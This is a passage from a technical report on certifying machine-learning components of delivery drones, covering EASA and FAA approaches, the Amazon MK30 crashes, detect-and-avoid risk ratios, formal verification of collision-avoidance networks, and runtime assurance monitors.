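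EASA can approve a product before the rules are finished by setting special conditions for a single project. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was already doing so for several manufacturers. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might cover runway overrun alerts and then traffic detection.

### The joint standard

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that should do for learned functions what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the standard's contents.

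The standard adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual pieces of software and hardware. This layer applies to the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, assured as a unit. For the wire detector, the constituent would include both the network and the code that prepares each image. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, design and train the model, and verify the result. They then follow the existing standards, which are unchanged. The committee also draws this process as a W, but its first V covers the machine learning and its second covers implementation and integration.

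The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic management. It accepts only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security and human factors. It stops at level C, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

That ceiling could exclude some drone components. If the wire detector were all that kept a drone from falling on someone, it would need level A, and the standard would not apply unless an independent safeguard were added to lower the level. EASA also does not accept a lower level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system.

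The standard was still unpublished in late October 2026. An SAE ballot on the draft that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard would need a report on reinforcement learning before it could cover that technique, and the target for that report is June 2027. EASA's draft guidance therefore now addresses reinforcement learning, but the standard that developers would use to comply does not yet cover it.

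### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, calls for working within existing rules wherever they suffice and beginning with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. It separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and addresses learned AI first. It also treats drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. That argument has limits for drones flying over homes, because the people at risk are on the ground and not all of them are customers of the service.

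Where its rules do not fit, the FAA uses issue papers, which record how it and one applicant will resolve a new certification question. Collins Aerospace took this route with its cruise-altitude adviser, which uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. Collins submitted a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The method applies to several FAA equipment standards.

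The FAA chose a good first case, but the same method may be harder to apply to a camera-based system. A conventional algorithm for choosing an altitude already existed, so Collins could check the network's answers against it. The maker of a wire detector has to survey gardens to get correct answers for comparison.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The last column shows how they apply to the invented detector.

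| Property | Meaning | For the wire detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Share of surveyed wires marked in the right place |
| Behaviour | Intended output inside the domain, unintended output outside it | What it reports at dusk, or for a 0.1-inch cable |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model is in use | Fewer than one wire missed in 1,000 |
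| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95%, from 5,000 test sites |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | Detections lost to blur or raindrops |
| Data completeness | How fully the data cover the valid inputs | About 42 sites for each of 120 combinations |

### Process or product

The FAA objects that the joint standard emphasizes how developers work, when it should emphasize evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA accepts DO-178C, which is also mostly about process, but a DO-178C project produces readable code as well. Because a training project doesn't, its assurance argument has to rely more on measurements of the finished model.

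The committee told the FAA that product safety is already built in. Developers must first grade failures, then set performance and data requirements at system level, and do more work where the consequences are worse. SAE International and EUROCAE call this approach performance-based and describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

The first part of that reply is persuasive. A company with good records but a poor wire detector could not pass, because the standard requires it to verify the trained model against its requirements and to check that the installed version performs the same way. The second part goes too far, because a performance threshold leaves out exposure. The same detector is more dangerous in a suburb with overhead cables than in one with buried cables.

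The FAA's list also depends on process. A perfect score on 5,000 test sites is not reliable evidence if the team had already tuned the network on those sites, or if the people who labelled them missed the thin wires. A reviewer would find these mistakes in the company's data-handling records, not by inspecting the finished network, and data handling is what the joint standard covers in most detail. For the wire detector, the six measurements would be the main evidence, and the process records would show whether to trust them. The two positions are closer than the argument between them suggests, although a manufacturer selling in both the US and Europe may still have to prepare two sets of evidence.

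### Tolleson: a crane that was not there at seven o'clock

After an accident, investigators can ask whether the obstacle was inside the function's operational design domain. If it was, the function missed something it was supposed to find. If it was outside, the function may have done all its makers promised, and the fault lies with whatever allowed the drone to fly there. Amazon has not published the domain of the MK30's perception system, so for its accidents the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

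On 1 October 2025 two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) factual narrative, as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The mobile crane reached the site at 5:30 a.m. At about 6:58, Amazon's ground crew made the first of its two daily scans and found no obstructions. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49 a drone flew into it about 1.25 miles from the depot, and the drone's battery caught fire.

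The crane's operator had stopped work and was assessing the damage when the second drone struck at 9:58. According to the matching file on NTSB Reports, that drone left the depot at 9:56, seven minutes after the first had stopped recording data. The NTSB does not explain why the second drone was still sent on the same route after the first was lost.

It was daylight and calm, with ten miles' visibility and no cloud ceiling, so the weather cannot have put the crane outside any reasonable operational design domain. The question is whether the drone's cameras were supposed to detect a crane at all while the drone was cruising.

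Some of Amazon's statements suggest they were. In an article about its safety tests, published months earlier, Amazon said it had challenged the MK30 by "erecting a crane and flying a helicopter in the drone's flight path". It did not give the results or say how the test crane compared with the one at Tolleson, which had a 67-foot lattice extension. A lattice is an open steel framework, which is harder to see than a solid boom.

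Other statements suggest instead that the drones were not expected to see the crane. When Amazon described the MK30's cameras, it mentioned obstacles when discussing the delivery descent and other aircraft when discussing the rest of the flight. The planned route is supposed to avoid known fixed obstacles by following a detailed model of the area. After the accident, Amazon added more visual inspections for cranes and said it was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", as quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. That statement would be hard to explain if the drones had been expected to see the crane and had missed it twice.

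On balance, the public evidence suggests that Amazon was relying on its map and its ground crew to keep the cruise route clear, and that the cameras were not required to handle the crane. If so, the protection failed because the scan took place at least half an hour before the crane went up, and the next was not due until about midday. If a narrow domain excludes an obstacle, somebody else has to make sure the drone avoids it.

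The height of the impact is also unclear. The crane's operator estimated that the drones struck 150 to 165 feet above the ground and that the crane reached about 197 feet. Flight data show both drones at about 200 feet as they approached, and the second stayed at that height until it began to fall. That fits a strike near the tip, so the operator's estimate may be low. The NTSB's narrative does not reconcile the figures, give a probable cause, or discuss what the cameras recorded.

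### Huntington Woods: a cable on the way up

An MK30 drone hit a fibre-optic cable in Michigan on 20 November 2026. Another had clipped a thin overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, just after completing a delivery, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). The Waco drone made an automatic emergency landing, nobody was hurt, and the NTSB did not investigate. After Waco, hitting a thin cable after a delivery was a known hazard, so Amazon would have had good reason to include it in the domain of any detector meant to protect that part of the flight.

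Whether Amazon did so is unknown. It has said that the MK30, while descending, can detect and steer around clotheslines that satellite images do not show. A clothesline is about as thin as a cable, but the drone hit the Michigan cable while climbing, and cameras that look down to find a clear landing area would not necessarily see a wire overhead.

It is also unclear how the drone came to be beneath the cable. The MK30 climbs straight up after a drop. In WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, the customer, Jim Brennan, recalls thinking that the drone was "going to come up under that wire" before it did. If it had also descended in that vertical column, it should have met the wire on the way down. It may have moved sideways during the descent, perhaps to avoid something else, or drifted while hovering, or passed the cable narrowly without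 detecting it. Each would be a different failure, and only the last is plainly a missed detection.

Whether the flight was inside the invented domain above depends heavily on the limits set beforehand. The climb was within the domain. The cable was "thin", but nobody has published its thickness, so it could fall on either side of the 0.2-inch limit. The crash happened at about 4:30 in the afternoon in late November, when the sun sets in Detroit shortly after five, so the sun was only about five degrees above the horizon. With a 10-degree limit, the delivery was outside the domain, and the mistake was to send the drone at all. With a limit of sunset, the same flight would have met the domain's light requirement. If a company could choose the limit after a crash, it could also choose the explanation for the crash. The developer therefore has to fix the domain before the function enters service,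 and the operator has to keep flights within it.

The FAA's preliminary report does not attribute the crash to a specific cause, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). The review is meant to establish how the drone hit the cable and whether the flight complied with the conditions that applied to it. Four facts would settle the question of the operational design domain: whether Amazon's map included the cable, whether any camera could see upwards during the climb, whether the perception system detected the cable during the descent, and what Amazon changed after Waco. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published any of them by early December.

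## Measuring how well a drone avoids other aircraft

Standards bodies have agreed on a common measure of how well a drone avoids other aircraft, whereas developers of wire detectors have to set their own target for missed wires. The measure, called the risk ratio, is the chance of a near collision when the drone uses an avoidance system divided by the chance when it doesn't, over the same encounters. It covers the whole detect-and-avoid process, so a drone with excellent cameras but slow reactions scores badly. Its weakness is that the figures come mostly from simulated traffic, because nobody can stage enough dangerous encounters in the air to calculate it.

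### From detection to manoeuvre

Suppose a helicopter is flying towards a delivery drone, which first has to detect it. Detecting it with cameras or microphones usually requires a learned function, but detecting it with an ADS-B receiver does not. Software then joins successive detections into a track, which is an estimate of the helicopter's position and velocity. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the position expected from earlier ones and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

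Next the software predicts where both aircraft will be over the following seconds and decides whether and how to manoeuvre. Engineers can write rules for this or compute a table of advice in advance. They can also train the software by trial and error, although *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such techniques as often brittle. Finally, the flight controller, usually ordinary code, carries out the manoeuvre.

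If the drone is cruising at 73 miles an hour head-on towards a helicopter at the same height doing 100 knots, the gap closes at about 276 feet per second. Assume the drone needs five seconds to detect, track and decide, and then descends at 15 feet per second (both figures are invented). To be 100 feet lower by the time the helicopter is 500 feet away, it must detect the helicopter at about 3,700 feet. To be 250 feet lower by the time the helicopter is 2,000 feet away, it must do so at about 8,000 feet, or a mile and a half. An MK30 flying outbound at 180 feet could not descend 250 feet and would have to turn instead.

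### Near collisions and well clear

The two sets of distances in that example come from ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), which covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Well clear is a wider margin, which a drone loses when a crewed aircraft is within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

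The near-collision distances were designed around crewed aircraft. They let a simulator treat each aircraft as a point, without modeling its wings and rotors. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions would be an actual collision.

ASTM sets limits on two ratios, one for near collisions and one for losses of well clear, so that a system cannot pass by leaving every manoeuvre to the last moment. The limits depend on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position.

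| Other aircraft | Near-collision risk ratio, at most | Loss-of-well-clear ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts over ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Has only a transponder, or nothing | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A ratio of 0.18 means the system must prevent at least 82 of every 100 near collisions, after subtracting any it causes. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) reports that DO-396, RTCA's standard for smaller drones, uses the same distances and ratios. The standard also has an optional near-collision zone of 50 feet by 15 feet for encounters between two small drones.

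The ASTM figures are from the 2023 edition. ASTM has since issued a 2025 edition and opened a revision of it, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, to refine the ratios and give guidance on new probabilistic definitions, so the limits may change. The 2023 edition covers only the avoidance of crewed aircraft, not cables, cranes, birds or other drones, so a drone could have met every limit in the table and still crashed at Tolleson or Huntington Woods.

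### A thousand simulated encounters

Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. 100 end in a near collision with the avoidance system switched off, and 8 do with it switched on. Of those 8, 6 also happen with the system off. In the other 2, the aircraft would have passed safely if the drone had not manoeuvred.

- Total risk ratio: 8 / 100 = 0.08
- Unresolved risk ratio: 6 / 100 = 0.06
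- Induced risk ratio: 2 / 100 = 0.02

The system prevented 94 of the 100 near collisions and caused 2 in the 900 encounters that would have ended safely. That makes 8 near collisions with the system, compared with 100 without it. The ratio, 0.08, is well below ASTM's limit of 0.18.

Induced near collisions need their own figure because the remedy is different. A developer can usually reduce unresolved near collisions by making the drone react earlier and more often, but each unnecessary manoeuvre could turn it into another aircraft's path. A second system with 1 unresolved and 7 induced near collisions would also score 0.08, though it would endanger seven aircraft that had been safe. Riedel reports that induced cases make up a significant part of the collisions in simulations of aircraft with avoidance systems, and two systems that do not coordinate can increase the danger.

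The induced ratio also depends on how many safe encounters the developer includes. The example has nine for every dangerous one. If real traffic had 99, and the system caused a near collision in the same share of them (2 in 900), it would cause 22 near collisions for every 100 that would have happened without it. The total ratio would rise from 0.08 to 0.28 and fail the limit. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many of the extra encounters would be so distant that the drone never reacted. But a system that performs well on a set of dangerous encounters could still cause near collisions in ordinary traffic.

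A thousand encounters are also too few. By the usual statistical formula for rare events, a count of 8 is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 3.5 to 16, so the total ratio could be between 0.035 and 0.16, which is low enough to pass. A count of 2 is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7, so the induced ratio remains very uncertain.

Like a detector's accuracy, even an exact ratio can't be converted into an accident rate without the number of encounters per hour. Suppose the drones fly 1,500 hours a day, as assumed earlier, and meet a crewed aircraft once every 1,000 hours, with one encounter in ten heading for a near collision. A system exactly at the 0.18 limit would then allow about ten near collisions a year. With one encounter every 100,000 hours, the same system would allow about one near collision every ten years.

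The ASTM ratios also assume that the equipment is working. Separate limits cover sensor failures, lost radio links and pilots who do not respond. In medium-risk airspace, which in ASTM's example includes flight below 500 feet over an urban area, the system must stop working less than once in 1,000 flight hours and give hazardously misleading information less than once in 10,000. JARUS states its ratios for the total system, so similar ASTM and JARUS figures may not be comparable.

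### Where the simulated encounters come from

An encounter model is a program that generates realistic close encounters between aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the main American ones. For the models behind the current airliner systems, researchers picked out the encounters in nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States and measured variables such as height, speed and turn rate. They fitted two Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each variable depends on others. The first network draws the starting conditions, for example a height and then a speed that is plausible at that height. The second changes the aircraft's climb, turn and acceleration from one moment to the next.

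If air traffic control is talking to the aircraft, their paths depend on each other, so the model has to generate them together. If the aircraft are flying visually without a controller's intervention, the model can generate each path separately and then combine them. Low-altitude delivery flights mostly need the second method.

The simulator then runs each encounter with the avoidance system off and again with it on, often millions of times. Near collisions are rare, so most runs reveal nothing. Developers therefore use importance sampling, which means generating dangerous encounters more often than the model would and reducing their weight afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is how likely the model is to produce encounter *x*, and *q*(*x*) is how likely the altered simulation is to produce it, the estimated chance of a near collision over *N* runs is

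P ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), summed over the runs that end in a near collision.

An encounter that the simulator made ten times too common therefore counts as a tenth of a near collision.

Flight tests check whether the simulation is realistic. For ACAS Xa, a new collision avoidance system for airliners, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, then flew the system around the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that these tests led to changes in the system's alerts and tracking. But the developers could not have calculated a risk ratio from 279 encounters that were all designed to keep the aircraft safely apart.

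### When real traffic differs from the model

The older Lincoln Laboratory models stopped at 500 feet above the ground because the radar data were too imprecise lower down, which excluded the airspace where delivery drones fly. Newer models use ADS-B broadcasts collected by volunteers and go down to 50 feet. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares the old and new models by generating a million three-minute flights from each.

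Helicopters turned and climbed much like small planes, with overlaps of about 90% or more between the older model and the helicopter model. But more than half of the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with less than a quarter for the other aircraft types, and the two models agreed on the combination of height and airspace only half the time. Underhill and Weinert conclude that a simulation using only the older model would probably be insufficient at low altitude. They recommend testing against every model and meeting the requirement for each.

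Separate results for each type of aircraft are safer than an average, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 against small planes and 0.30 against low-flying helicopters. If helicopters account for 10% of the near collisions that would happen without the system, and small planes for the rest, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075. Near a hospital with a busy helipad, helicopters might account for 60%, which would raise the ratio to 0.20 and turn a comfortable pass into a failure with the same drone and software.

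The models have a more basic gap, because all the newer data come from aircraft that broadcast their positions. Researchers have to assume that aircraft that don't broadcast fly in a similar way. Underhill and Weinert found good support for this assumption among small single-engine planes but were less confident about multi-engine planes. Gliders, balloons and ultralights have separate models.

Pilots can also behave differently from what the simulation assumes. Musavi (2017), in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cites research in which only 13% of pilot responses matched the pilot model used in developing TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. A drone like the MK30 avoids this problem on its own side because it reacts without its operator, but the pilot of the other aircraft can still do something unexpected. The small-drone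 standards assume that this pilot cannot see the drone and so will not manoeuvre. Riedel warns that bright strobe lights on a drone could undermine this assumption. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025) reports flight tests of how well pilots see other aircraft, run by ASSURE, a university research group that works for the FAA. ASTM plans to consider ASSURE's research in its revision.

### The ACAS family

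TCAS relies on hand-written rules. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and, if the projected paths come too close, tells the pilot to climb or descend. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft has it and about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both do and their pilots comply. The rules interact in ways that are hard to foresee, so even a small change requires extensive analysis.

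Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed in advance. For vertical manoeuvres, each entry describes a situation by the height difference, both climb rates, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. It gives the expected cost of every available action, with a large cost for a collision and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. The designers start at the moment of possible collision and work backwards:

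*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *Q* is the expected cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the chance that situation *s′* comes next, and the minimum is over the actions *a′* available then. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert has a cost of 100. If waiting carries a 0.5% risk of collision, its expected cost is 50, so the system stays silent. If the risk rises to 3%, the expected cost of waiting is 300. An alert that reduces the risk to 0.5% has an expected cost of 150, so the system alerts. In flight, the software averages each action's expected cost over the positions where the other aircraft might be and picks the action with the lowest average.

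The designers calculate this table from a stated model of how aircraft move, so although the method resembles machine learning, the table is not a learned function in the sense used here. There are versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), large drones (ACAS Xu) and smaller drones (ACAS sXu), and one for helicopters (ACAS Xr) is in development.

ACAS sXu is the version in DO-396, and ASTM intends it as a reference design for its own standard. The drone must receive ADS-B and, if it may meet aircraft that do not transmit, must also have at least one sensor that can detect them. It is not allowed to broadcast over ADS-B, so the drone alone must give way. ACAS sXu can treat terrain and obstacles as stationary aircraft, but it always gives real aircraft priority because its designers consider a small drone hitting the ground less serious than one hitting a plane. Over a suburb, this leaves a risk to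 people on the ground that the near-collision ratio does not include.

RTCA publishes the ACAS X logic as code, so manufacturers need not write their own. A good safety result for this shared logic does not automatically apply to every drone that uses it. In NASA simulations, Wu and Lee (2020) found that sensor measurement errors worsened the safety results considerably. A manufacturer that connects an inaccurate camera to the well-tested logic therefore has to recalculate the risk ratio for the combination.

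### Proofs about neural networks

Simulation covers a sample of encounters, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every case in a defined set. Formal verification became prominent in this field because the ACAS Xu table was too big for typical aircraft computers. Researchers compressed an early version of the table into small neural networks, which became one of the first test cases for proving properties of neural networks.

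In 2017 a Stanford group that included Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the designers of ACAS X, published a solver called Reluplex. The group applied it to 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lost vertical separation. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Because each neuron can be in either of two states, there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, which rules out most combinations without checking them.

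The group checked ten properties, several of them on only one network. One property was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours of total computing time. Another property took about 110 hours to prove on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining four. For some properties, Reluplex found counterexamples, specific inputs that made the network give a wrong answer.

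The proofs covered only the stated range of inputs. In the straight-ahead case, the other aircraft was 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both were flying at more than 950 feet per second, so they were less than a second from meeting. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but by itself it does not show whether the network would have given useful advice ten seconds earlier.

Later solvers are much faster, and by 2021 the best could settle most of the same questions in under two minutes each. Some, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, can handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change the network's answer. This helps show that a camera-based detector is robust, but it does not prove that the detector will find every helicopter, because there is no written definition of a helicopter in terms of pixels. Valentin, Katz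 and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, likewise note that formal methods often need strong assumptions and scale poorly to complex problems.

### From a network to a flight

A network can satisfy all its properties and still steer a drone into a collision, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which it gives the next. To prove that an encounter is safe, researchers have to analyse the network and aircraft together as a loop. They divide the possible situations into small cells, use a solver to find every piece of advice the network could give within each cell, and calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells leads to a collision, the loop is safe under the assumptions used.

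In 2019 Kyle Julian and Kochenderfer did this for simplified networks modelled on ACAS X and proved them safe, provided that the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they loosened the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found that the early ACAS Xu networks allowed collisions even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Reluplex had proved individual properties of these same networks. The collisions are not evidence against the published standard, which uses tables instead of the early networks.

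A proof that a drone will avoid other aircraft in real flight would have to account for sensor errors, delays, wind and the other pilot's choices, with limits on each that hold in practice. It would also have to assume that the drone had detected the other aircraft, which is the most doubtful assumption for small drones.

### Aircraft that do not broadcast

Drone companies told GAO for its February 2026 audit that receiving ADS-B, the method behind most BVLOS waivers, was the most effective way to detect low-flying aircraft that broadcast their position. But a drone that had only an ADS-B receiver and avoided all of these aircraft would still have an overall risk ratio of 0.20 if one in five of the near collisions expected without an avoidance system involved an aircraft that did not broadcast. ASTM sets separate limits for aircraft that broadcast and those that do not, so a drone cannot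 meet them through a good average alone. However, it allows regulators to waive the requirement to detect aircraft that do not broadcast where such encounters are demonstrably very rare.

| Sensor | Main advantage | Limits reported to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Long range, with precise position and speed | Misses aircraft that do not transmit; hills block the signal; GPS jamming or false GPS signals corrupt it |
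| Camera | Can see aircraft that do not transmit, in all directions | Confuses birds with aircraft; clouds interfere; works less well at night than radar |
| Microphones | Can hear aircraft that do not transmit | Pick up wind and road traffic; work best in quiet, remote places |
| Ground radar | Works day and night | Can have a short range; hard to move, so it ties the drone to one area |

Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest option today would be ADS-B plus a second sensor, which would also help if GPS failed. A drone company objected that extra equipment adds weight, and a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. Both could be right. The audit cannot settle the question because it gives no detection rates for the sensors and relies largely on interviews with 25 organisations, which GAO says do not represent the whole industry. A fair comparison would need risk ratios for the same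 drone with and without the second sensor, including the effect of the added weight on how well it manoeuvres.

Making more aircraft transmit would also help, but progress has been slow. The FAA has set standards for a simple beacon that aircraft that don't already transmit could carry, but no company makes it, partly because of the cost. In 2024 the FAA tested portable ADS-B units and found that the signal weakened depending on where the unit sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. Some pilots also don't want to be tracked. The FAA's proposed BVLOS rule would give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast, but this wouldn't help drones detect them.

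The FAA's long-term plan is for all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities in service by about 2035. Small drones generally may not transmit over ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequency, so they need a new technology to share their positions. GAO found that the FAA had not set out who would develop it or by when, and that the FAA's published milestones for drone detect and avoid stopped in 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA develop and begin specific actions, with clear roles for government and industry, estimated costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress has required the FAA to produce an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

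## Runtime assurance: a verified safeguard around an unverified function

Drones mostly depend on learned functions to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and nobody can verify these functions as thoroughly as ordinary code. Runtime assurance is a way to use such a function anyway. The complex function flies the drone while a simple, verified monitor checks for danger and, if necessary, hands control to a verified fallback, such as braking to a hover. The safety argument then rests mainly on the monitor and the fallback, which can be small enough for conventional certification.

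Runtime assurance differs from redundancy, which means carrying a spare. Its fallback is different from the main function, and its monitor checks whether the aircraft is still safe instead of whether copies agree. Three copies of a flight computer protect against a burnt-out chip, but if all three run the same software, they make the same mistake at the same moment.

A geofence is a boundary that the drone must not cross. It can serve as one of a monitor's rules, but somebody still has to work out when the drone must start braking and whether it can stop. A geofence also does not protect against hazards inside the boundary, such as the crane at Tolleson.

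A human supervisor can act as a monitor, but people react slowly. If a supervisor takes ten seconds to notice a problem, understand it and respond, a drone flying at 20 metres per second (m/s), about 45 miles an hour, travels 200 metres in that time. An automatic monitor reacts in a fraction of a second, and engineers can measure its delay.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while the machine it controlled was running. The new controller runs alongside an older, simpler one that engineers trust. Beforehand, the engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety. The new controller stays in charge inside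 that region, and the software switches to the simple one before the machine leaves it. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same approach. Its main flight controller is sophisticated and was written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747.

ASTM turned the approach into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017, and a 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. The standard describes an architecture and a method but, unlike ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard, does not set a risk ratio to meet.

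The architecture's four main parts are a complex function, a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback. The complex function might be a learned route planner, or a detector and the software that steers around whatever it finds. The monitor compares measured quantities, such as position, speed and battery charge, with fixed limits. The switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when the complex function regains control. If the complex function regained control as soon as the drone was back inside its limits, it could repeatedly fly the drone straight at the boundary. The fallback might be a hover, a return to base, a landing or a parachute.

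Amazon's MK30 has a monitoring computer and a backup controller, but Amazon has not published enough detail to show whether the design follows F3269.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s towards a boundary. The monitor and the controls need 0.5 seconds to respond, and the drone can brake at 4 m/s². It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow, and braking takes another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres from the boundary. In general,

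*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* the delay and *a* the braking deceleration.

The 60-metre figure is for perfect sensors and still air. The table adds invented but plausible errors cumulatively, one at a time. The tailwind increases the drone's speed over the ground and opposes its braking.

| Added condition | True speed | Delay distance | Braking distance | Position error | Total |
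|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| Position wrong by 3 m | 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 3 m | 63 m |
| Speed reading 1 m/s too low | 21 m/s | 10.5 m | 55.1 m | 3 m | 68.6 m |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s | 26 m/s | 13 m | 84.5 m | 3 m | 100.5 m |
| Wind cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 26 m/s | 13 m | 112.7 m | 3 m | 128.7 m |

Under the conditions in the last row, a monitor that still acted at 60 metres would let the drone cross the boundary at about 20 m/s, its intended speed.

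A fixed margin of 129 metres would be safe here, but it would prevent deliveries to any house within 129 metres of the boundary. At 5 m/s in still air, the drone needs less than 6 metres to stop. A better rule continuously recalculates the stopping distance from the current ground speed and adds a margin for what the drone cannot measure well.

### Why the complex function might need less assurance

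The attraction of runtime assurance is that an accident needs two failures. The complex function has to make a dangerous error, and the safeguard has to fail when it does:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × chance that the safeguard fails, given an error.

If the function makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours and the safeguard fails one time in 10,000, accidents happen once in 10 million hours. Flight tests cannot realistically show that the function alone is that safe, but a fleet of Amazon's size could show in two days that it makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 hours. A developer could retrain the function and repeat the test, because the safeguard would not change.

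The safeguard's failure rate of one in 10,000 is hard to demonstrate. By the statistical rule used earlier, a test would need about 30,000 independent interventions without a failure. That is possible in simulation, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated errors were. Otherwise, the developer has to argue from the design, using four premises: the monitor detects the hazard, it acts in time, the fallback is safe from every state it may inherit, and no single fault defeats both the function and its safeguard. If only 1% of the function's dangerous errors have a cause that also disables the safeguard, the safeguard fails in at least one of every 100 such errors. The accident rate then rises to at least one in 100,000 hours, however well engineers have verified the monitor's code.

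Regulators accept the reasoning only in part, since EASA does not lower a learned component's design assurance level just because the component is part of a larger system.

### Detecting the hazard

A monitor can easily check whether a drone is inside a boundary, because the drone measures its own position. Checking a learned person detector is much harder, because the monitor would have to find people below the drone that the detector had missed. If engineers could write a simple, verified program that found people in pictures, they would not need the learned detector.

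A network can be very confident and badly wrong when its input is unlike its training data, so its own confidence is not a reliable monitor. Valentin and colleagues therefore check the network's answer against the known shape of a runway, which the network cannot alter. Their network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image and estimates its likely error for each. Software then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, works out where the surveyed corners should appear from there, and measures the mismatch. GPS receivers use a similar method to reject a faulty satellite signal. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and calculating position and orientation uses six, which leaves only two for detecting a mistake.

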